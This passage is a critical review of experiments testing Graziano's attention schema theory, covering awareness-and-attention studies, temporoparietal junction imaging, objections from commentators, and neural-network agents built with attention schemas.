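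However, Wilterson and colleagues tested each shift only against zero, not against the other shifts. The difference between 10.4 and 3.8 milliseconds has a standard error of about 5.2, so it could easily be due to chance. They then ran 600 trials instead of 200 with 36 people who couldn't see the ring. There was no clear shift in the first 500 trials, but in the last 100 the shift was 10.7 milliseconds, about as large as in the people who could see the ring.

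Wilterson and colleagues suggest that there may be two kinds of learning, a fast one that uses a model and a slow one that doesn't, though they admit that their results only hint at this. The late shift is hard to reconcile with Graziano's later statement that "consciousness is necessary for the control of attention". The results better fit the weaker claim that awareness makes this control quicker to learn.

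They also tested whether people learned a general rule or a separate habit for each place. They trained 44 people with rings at 16 places and then added six new places. In the first block of trials, people were also 13.7 milliseconds faster at the new places when the target appeared on the side that had been likelier in training. The effect soon faded, as it should have, because the target was equally likely to appear on either side at the new places. Learning to move the arm spreads to nearby movements in much the same way, and researchers regard that as evidence for a model of the arm. But a rule about the screen, such as "prepare for something just to the right of the ring," would also spread to new places without being a model of attention.

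### Could weak signals explain the results?

To stop people from seeing something, experimenters usually have to make it faint, brief or masked, and any of these could affect the control of attention directly. This could explain Tsushima and colleagues' result. The brain may suppress a distractor only when its signal is strong enough, so a weaker signal could disturb the task without being suppressed, and no model of attention would be involved.

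Webb and colleagues argue that signal strength can't explain their results, because people didn't pay less attention overall to the spots they missed. That rules out the simplest version, in which a weaker signal just draws less attention, but suppression might still begin only once a signal is strong enough. In their experiments with the spot, the timing of the rings also differed between visible and hidden spots, which might have changed how attention rose and fell. The faint dots avoid this problem, since people saw some and missed others under the same conditions. Even there, a dot strong enough to be visible may already draw about as much attention as it can, so differences in contrast would have less effect.

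The learning experiments have a similar weakness. The visible ring was red, the hidden one was black, and both were followed by black rings. The brain may register the hidden ring long enough to attend to it, but not long enough to connect it with a target half a second later. Global workspace theorists could readily accept this, since they think conscious signals are the ones the brain sustains and shares widely. Wilterson and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations are possible. Their results and those of Webb and colleagues are evidence that awareness and control go together, but much weaker evidence that a model of attention is responsible for both.

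### Awareness without attention

Because a model can be wrong in either direction, Graziano's theory could also allow awareness without attention. Researchers dispute whether this happens. Graziano and Webb expect it to be uncommon because the brain may need attention to join the schema to its representation of the object, and because an unattended object has a weak signal, which makes it harder to report.

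A few cases of awareness without attention would therefore do the theory little harm. If independent measures showed that such cases were common, the problem would be much more serious, because a model that was wrong so often would be of little use for controlling attention. Graziano and Webb don't specify how often is too often, so their theory is easier to test on attention without awareness.

### Artificial agents with an attention schema

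Nobody can remove only the attention schema from a person, but it can easily be removed from a computer program. Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, trained an artificial neural network to play a simple game of catch. The network saw a grid of 10 × 10 pixels. A ball, shown as one black pixel, moved down the grid in ten steps, first diagonally and then straight, so its landing place was hard to predict. At every step, each of the other pixels had a 50% chance of being black, which made the ball very hard to find. A movable 3 × 3 square, the "spotlight" of attention, was free of this noise.

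The network's attention schema was a second 10 × 10 grid that showed where the spotlight was and contained nothing about the ball. At each step the network moved the spotlight and a paddle at the bottom of the screen. It gained half a point if the ball was inside the spotlight and lost half a point if it wasn't, so a perfect tracking score was 5. It also gained two points for a catch and lost two for a miss.

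After 150,000 training games, the tracking score reached about 3.5, which means the network kept the ball in the spotlight for 8.5 of the ten steps. Networks trained without the second grid reached only about 0.4, or 5.4 steps. Switching off the second grid in a network that had learned to use it also made performance much worse, though that is less surprising.

Wilterson and Graziano argue that the network could have located its spotlight from the noisy grid. This is their answer to the objection that a network will obviously do badly if it can't locate its spotlight. The spotlight leaves a clear 3 × 3 patch with at most one black pixel, the ball. A patch of noise that size has 2⁹ = 512 equally likely patterns, and only ten of them have at most one black pixel (one with none and nine with one), so the probability that it looks like the spotlight is 10/512, or about 2%. A single picture may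 still contain a few misleading patches, especially ones that overlap the spotlight, but the network could also use stored information from earlier pictures, which would help because the spotlight moved only one step at a time.

So the network could in principle have derived all the information in the second grid, but the grid made that information much easier to use. Wilterson and Graziano accept that a larger network, or one with more training, might have managed without it. They built the grid themselves and kept it accurate, so their experiment couldn't show whether a network would develop a schema of its own.

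In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024), Piefke, Doerig and colleagues examined that possibility. Their agent played much the same game, but the black square in its second grid no longer followed the spotlight automatically, and the agent could move it freely. With 50% noise, the agent scored 3.74 out of 4 for tracking. When the researchers made the square move at random, the score fell to 0.93, and an agent trained without the second grid scored −0.39.

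The agent learned to make the square a partial guide to the spotlight's position rather than an exact copy. When Piefke and colleagues trained separate networks to locate the spotlight, those given only the noisy picture were right 60% of the time, and those given both the picture and the square were right 81% of the time. An agent with an exact copy of the spotlight's position did no better at the game, so the partial information was enough.

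The researchers had still given the agent a good start, because the square was the same size as the spotlight, began in the same place and moved down at the same rate. Even when the square moved sideways at random, a network could work out the spotlight's position from it 40% of the time, compared with 61% after the agent had learned to use it. The agent had no other memory, so it may have used the square partly to store information. Piefke and colleagues plan to try a less structured resource, which would be a better test of whether a schema can develop by itself.

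They also found that the square was most useful at 50% noise. When every pixel outside the spotlight was black, the spotlight was obvious and the agent hardly needed the square. This affects how far the results apply to brains, because attention in a brain suppresses competing signals, which could make its position easier to detect. Piefke and colleagues point out that real scenes also contain distractions, which could make its position harder to detect.

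These agents show that keeping track of attention can be very useful when its position is hard to infer from the senses, but not that human brains are in that situation or that awareness is how the brain keeps track. Wilterson and Graziano answer "yes and no" to the question of whether their agent is conscious, because it has a simple version of some of the information that may lead people to believe they are conscious. But the agent never reports being aware of anything, so it can't be used to test whether a model that improves control of attention also produces claims of awareness.

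## How people model each other's attention

The artificial agents in those games only had to keep track of their own attention. People also have to keep track of one another's, and in 2011 Graziano and Kastner made this ability the basis of their account of awareness.

### Abel, Bill and the cup

When Abel watches Bill look at a coffee cup, Abel's brain represents an awareness that comes from Bill and is directed at the cup. This is physically inaccurate, since light travels from the cup to Bill and nothing travels back. But it is useful to Abel, because people act mainly on what they are attending to. If Bill is attending to the cup and not the door, Abel can guess that Bill may reach for the cup and may not notice someone coming in.

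According to Graziano and Kastner, the purest case of perceiving someone else's awareness is the eerie feeling of being stared at from behind. People have no face or voice to interpret, yet they seem to sense an awareness located behind them and directed at them.

When Abel reports his own awareness of the cup, he uses the same machinery on himself. A rival view, simulation theory, starts from the self and holds that people understand others by recreating the other person's state in their own brains. Some of its support comes from mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey grasps something and when it sees someone else do so. Graziano and Kastner saw two problems with simulation on its own. Abel would need some way to tell Bill's happiness from his own, and he would have to know roughly what Bill felt before he could simulate it. They suggested that the social machinery first builds a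 rough model of Bill's mind and attaches it to Bill's location, and that simulation then adds detail.

### Three predictions

Graziano and Kastner made three predictions about the brain's social machinery, mainly the right temporoparietal junction and superior temporal sulcus. Damage to it should impair a person's own awareness, its activity should follow the person's own attention, and it should build a model of the person's own mind.

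Several findings support calling the superior temporal sulcus (STS) and the temporoparietal junction (TPJ) social regions. The STS responds when people watch someone's gaze or see someone reach for an object, and even when they see simple shapes that seem to move on purpose. The TPJ is active when people reason about what others believe, and patients with damage there do so less well.

For the first prediction, they considered hemispatial neglect, in which people lose awareness of one side of space, usually the left, after damage to the right side of the brain. Patients fail to notice or react to anything on that side, and can lose the idea that it exists. Some researchers trace the most severe neglect to the right TPJ or STS, and others to the parietal lobe.

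Graziano and Kastner thought the two standard tests might explain part of this disagreement. In one, patients cross out short lines scattered over a page and miss the lines they are unaware of. In the other, they mark the middle of one long line. They remain aware of that line, so a misplaced mark shows a bias rather than a loss of awareness. Researchers who used the crossing-out test tended to find damage in the STS. Graziano and Kastner therefore expected two kinds of neglect, one from damage to the network that controls attention and one from damage to the regions that model it. But people have to attend to lines to cross them out, so the test can't distinguish losing the model of attention from losing attention.

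The evidence for the second prediction was already disputed. The right TPJ and the neighbouring STS respond when something appears unexpectedly, and some researchers concluded that these regions handle attention in general and have no special social role. Graziano and Kastner argued that a region that models attention should respond when attention shifts. Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009), in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, had used high-resolution scans to argue that attention and theory of mind belong to separate parts of the right TPJ. Graziano and Kastner replied that the active areas overlapped, although their peaks were apart, and that related functions tend to be side by side in the cortex. This is reasonable, but if neighbouring regions support the theory as well as a single shared region would, such scans can't test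 whether the same machinery performs both functions.

Out-of-body illusions were the main evidence for the third prediction. In 2002 Olaf Blanke and colleagues electrically stimulated the right TPJ of an awake person, who then felt as if they were floating outside their body. Other experimenters have used virtual reality to shift healthy people's sense of where they are by manipulating what they see and feel. Graziano and Kastner concluded that the brain must compute a location for awareness, since the computation can go wrong. The illusions show that the brain computes where the self is, but they are weaker evidence about awareness, because a person who feels as if they are floating near the ceiling is still aware.

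### Objections and replies

In one of the ten commentaries published with the article, the philosophers Peter Carruthers and Vincent Picciuto liked the theory but thought that neglect was poor evidence for it. They argued that if damage removed only the representation of awareness, information about the lines would still spread through the brain. Patients should still be able to cross the lines out, or say quickly that one was there, but they would be unable to distinguish what was there from what they seemed to see. Patients with neglect lose much more, so Carruthers and Picciuto attributed neglect to damaged attention.

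Graziano and Kastner replied that this made awareness a by-product with no effect on behaviour. They thought that awareness and attention strengthen each other, like "two mirrors facing each other", so losing one would severely impair the other. The reply is unfair to Carruthers and Picciuto, who had predicted specific effects on behaviour. It became more plausible once Graziano proposed that the schema controls attention, but it still doesn't make neglect usable as evidence, because if awareness and attention fail together, the patient's symptoms don't show which failed first.

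Chris Frith, a neuroscientist who also links consciousness to social life, pointed out that people often track where others are looking without being aware of doing so. He doubted that this could explain awareness. Graziano and Kastner answered that Abel's model of Bill's attention only makes Bill seem aware. For Abel to be aware that he is tracking Bill, his brain must also model his own attention to Bill. This deals with Frith's objection, but he also asked what the feeling of being aware adds to the computation, and they did not address that in their reply.

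The neuroscientist Christof Koch complained that the theory covered only the location of attention. Abel is also aware of the cup's colour and texture, and people can be intensely aware of a smell or a toothache that no onlooker could locate. Graziano and Kastner replied that their model covers anything a person can attend to, including smells and thoughts. Koch had read them too narrowly, but the toothache still raises the question of why machinery for watching other people would represent something that other people can't see. Their best answer is probably that people have much more information about themselves than about anyone else. The question is also much easier to answer if the schema evolved to control a person's own attention.

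Michiel van Elk and Blanke thought the sense of one's own body came first. Infants show some awareness of their bodies within months, whereas an understanding of other minds emerges gradually from about the age of four. Van Elk and Blanke also distinguished where people feel they are located from the point from which they seem to see the world, since the two can differ in neurological patients. Graziano and Kastner accepted most of this but argued that a model of the body contains no information about awareness.

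That may be true, but it doesn't address the order in which children develop. They gave a better answer to another commentator, David Leopold, saying that modeling attention requires much less than understanding that someone has a false belief. Children might therefore do it well before age four. In Graziano's later account of evolution, modeling one's own attention also comes before modeling the attention of others.

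Rogier Kievit and Hilde Geurts suggested autism as a test of whether people use the same machinery to model themselves and others. If they do, people who have difficulty with one should have difficulty with the other. In one study, about half of autistic people had severe difficulty experiencing their own emotions, compared with 10% of the general population. But in another, autistic people showed as much empathy as others once the researchers took this difficulty into account, which suggests that the difficulty is separate from autism.

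Graziano and Kastner cited only the favorable part of this evidence, and wrote that autism may involve some loss of awareness of mental processes. At the end of the same reply, they said that their theory does not predict that awareness should fade with any autism-like disability. They should have kept to the second position, because the theory is about experience, and having trouble recognizing one's own sadness is very different from having no experience.

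### Later tests of the TPJ

The reply also proposed a stricter test. Researchers could find the exact brain areas that are active when a person models someone else's attention, disrupt those areas, and see whether the person's own awareness suffers.

In *Attributing awareness to oneself and to others*, Kelly, Webb and colleagues (2014) scanned people who were judging the awareness of a cartoon face, and found activity in the temporoparietal junction (TPJ) on both sides of the brain. They then briefly disrupted the same places with a single magnetic pulse. People became worse at detecting visual stimuli, as patients with neglect are. Pulses to nearby places that had not been active during the face task had no significant effect.

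This is probably the best evidence that the brain uses some of the same machinery for both purposes, because the experimenters intervened in the brain and used nearby control sites. But a pulse interferes with everything a piece of cortex does. If it disrupted attention, people would miss stimuli whether or not the region models awareness.

Graziano and others tried to separate attention from awareness in a 2016 experiment. They scanned people who were aware of a stimulus in one condition and unaware of it in another, and tried to match the attention it drew in the two conditions. Awareness was associated with activity in networks that overlap the temporoparietal junction (TPJ). Morales and colleagues objected that attention was not perfectly matched. Graziano (2018), in *The temporoparietal junction and awareness*, agreed that attention behaves differently with and without awareness, but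 argued that experimenters can still roughly equate its level. This is difficult because, as his behavioural experiments with Webb and Kean show, attention to visible and hidden spots could match at one moment and differ at the next.

*Attention, Awareness, and the Right Temporoparietal Junction* (Wilterson, Nastase and colleagues, 2021) continued this line of research. In his 2022 review, Graziano writes that several studies link activity in the temporoparietal junction to the interaction between attention and reported awareness. One group interpreted this activity as correcting errors in a predictive model of attention.

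Guterstam, Bio and colleagues (2021), in *Temporo-parietal cortex involved in modeling one’s own and others’ attention*, investigated what information people's models of attention contain. They argue that a model of someone else's attention must include more than gaze direction, because people on the phone can often tell when the other person is distracted. They scanned 32 people while each read 80 very short stories about attention. In some stories, a character looked for an object such as a red tie (top-down attention). In others, the object caught the character's eye (bottom-up attention). Half the stories were about another person and half were about "you".

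The researchers then trained a computer program to tell from brain activity which kind of attention a story described. Using activity in the left TPJ, the program was right 52.9% of the time, a small but statistically significant improvement on the 50% expected from guessing. Using the right TPJ, it was right 51.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. Graziano and Kastner had mainly emphasized the right side.

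Guterstam and colleagues had also predicted that the brain would distinguish the two kinds of attention to a different extent in stories about oneself and stories about others. They found no sign of this, so they looked for a similarity instead, training the program on one set of stories and testing it on the other. The program was right 51.9% of the time, which they took as evidence that the brain represents attention similarly in both cases.

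That conclusion fits the theory, but they tested it only after their original prediction had failed. There is also a simpler explanation. The stories used the same kinds of phrases, such as "looking for" and "notices", whoever they were about. A region that responded to the meaning of those phrases would produce the same result without modeling anyone's attention. Guterstam and colleagues suggest that the effect may have been on the left because the task involved reading, which makes this explanation harder to dismiss.

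### Gaze as a beam

In Abel's model of Bill, awareness travels from Bill to the cup. Graziano's 2022 review describes how he, Guterstam and others found signs that people's brains represent gaze in almost exactly this way. In one experiment, people judged how far an object could tilt before it fell. They thought it more likely to tip over when a face was gazing at it, as if the gaze were pushing it.

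Other experiments looked for motion directly. After people watch something move in one direction, their perception of motion is biased the other way. Looking at a face that was staring at an object produced a measurable effect of this kind, as well as activity in area MT, which processes visual motion, though people weren't aware of seeing anything move. The effect disappeared if the face wore a blindfold or if people believed it was attending to something else.

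The imaginary motion may also be useful. When people judged which of several faces was paying most attention to an object, experimenters could sway them by adding faint, hidden motion from a face to the object. Graziano compares this to drawing arrows on the social world. He thinks the brain's motion detectors were adapted for this purpose through evolution, with the signal remaining too weak to interfere with normal vision.

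The blindfold result makes it unlikely that a face works just as a pointer, like an arrow on a sign. The apparent push on the object is more open to interpretation. *The Radically Embodied Conscious Cybernetic Bayesian Brain*, a 2021 paper, offers a different explanation, in which people perceive objects partly through models of their own bodies and of possible actions. It points out that a beam from the eyes should always push an object away from the person looking at it, so variations on the experiment could test the two explanations against each other.

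Graziano and colleagues connect the beams to old beliefs about the evil eye, auras and spirits. They think the same crude model of the mind lies behind the belief in a non-physical consciousness. They argue that science has discredited the idea that minds send out forces, and that people should now be just as suspicious of the idea that minds contain an intangible experience. The experiments show how wrong a useful model of attention can be, but they don't show that people model their *own* attention in this way, which the argument depends on.

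### Artificial agents that model each other

Artificial agents offer another way to test whether modeling one's own attention helps with modeling someone else's. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) trained teams of agents on two cooperative games. In one, agents that could each see only part of the scene had to avoid ghosts. In the other, two agents cleaned a maze together. The researchers compared five ways of connecting attention to a second network. In the version closest to Graziano's theory, the second network learned to predict the agent's attention and could suppress parts of it.

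This version did best, though Liu and colleagues call its advantage marginal and their results preliminary. They leave for future work the question of whether the second network could represent another agent's attention, so the agents may have cooperated better just because each controlled its own attention better.

Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) tested that question more directly in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*. They adapted Liu and colleagues' design, using transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots. A "sender" network sorted pictures, for example into golf balls and garbage trucks, while the researchers recorded its attention. A "receiver" network then had to learn to tell real recordings from scrambled ones. Each figure below is the average of 27 measurements, and guessing would give 50%.

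| | Receiver with a schema | Receiver without a schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without a schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

A schema helped the receiver by about ten percentage points when the sender also had one, but by less than two when the sender didn't, a gain that could easily be due to chance. The sender's schema mattered far more than the receiver's. Farrell and colleagues suggest that a network that learns to predict itself also becomes simpler and more regular, which makes it easier for others to predict. They speculate that self-models may do the same for people, which would help them cooperate but could be a disadvantage in competition.

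This idea differs from the one that Abel and Bill illustrate, in which the person doing the modeling benefits. But the result may have another explanation, because the schema also switched off some of the sender's attention scores before the researchers recorded them. Recordings with many zeros in a regular arrangement could be easier to tell from scrambled ones, even if the network had never learned to predict itself. Farrell and colleagues showed that the schema didn't make networks better at sorting pictures or at learning to sort new ones, which rules out a general benefit from extra complexity but not this explanation. A network that could switch off scores but didn't predict its attention would be a better comparison.

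They also had pairs of networks colour in a picture together. On each turn, both networks chose pixels without knowing the other's choice, and they shared a reward of 0.5*n*/(1 + 1.7*m*), where *n* is the number of newly coloured pixels and *m* is the number that both chose. If they coloured 40 new pixels with no overlap, their reward was 20. A single overlapping pixel would cut this to 7.4, so predicting the partner's choices helped each network.

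Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned an average of 2.04, mixed pairs earned 1.91, and pairs without a schema earned 1.76. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema learned to colour more and more pixels, while its partner coloured few. Farrell and colleagues infer that the schema made a network easier for its partner to predict. That may be true, but a network that colours few pixels is also easier to avoid, even if it is unpredictable.

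*Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) builds a schema into transformers to help them manage their own attention. This is more relevant to Graziano's claim about control than to his claim about other minds.
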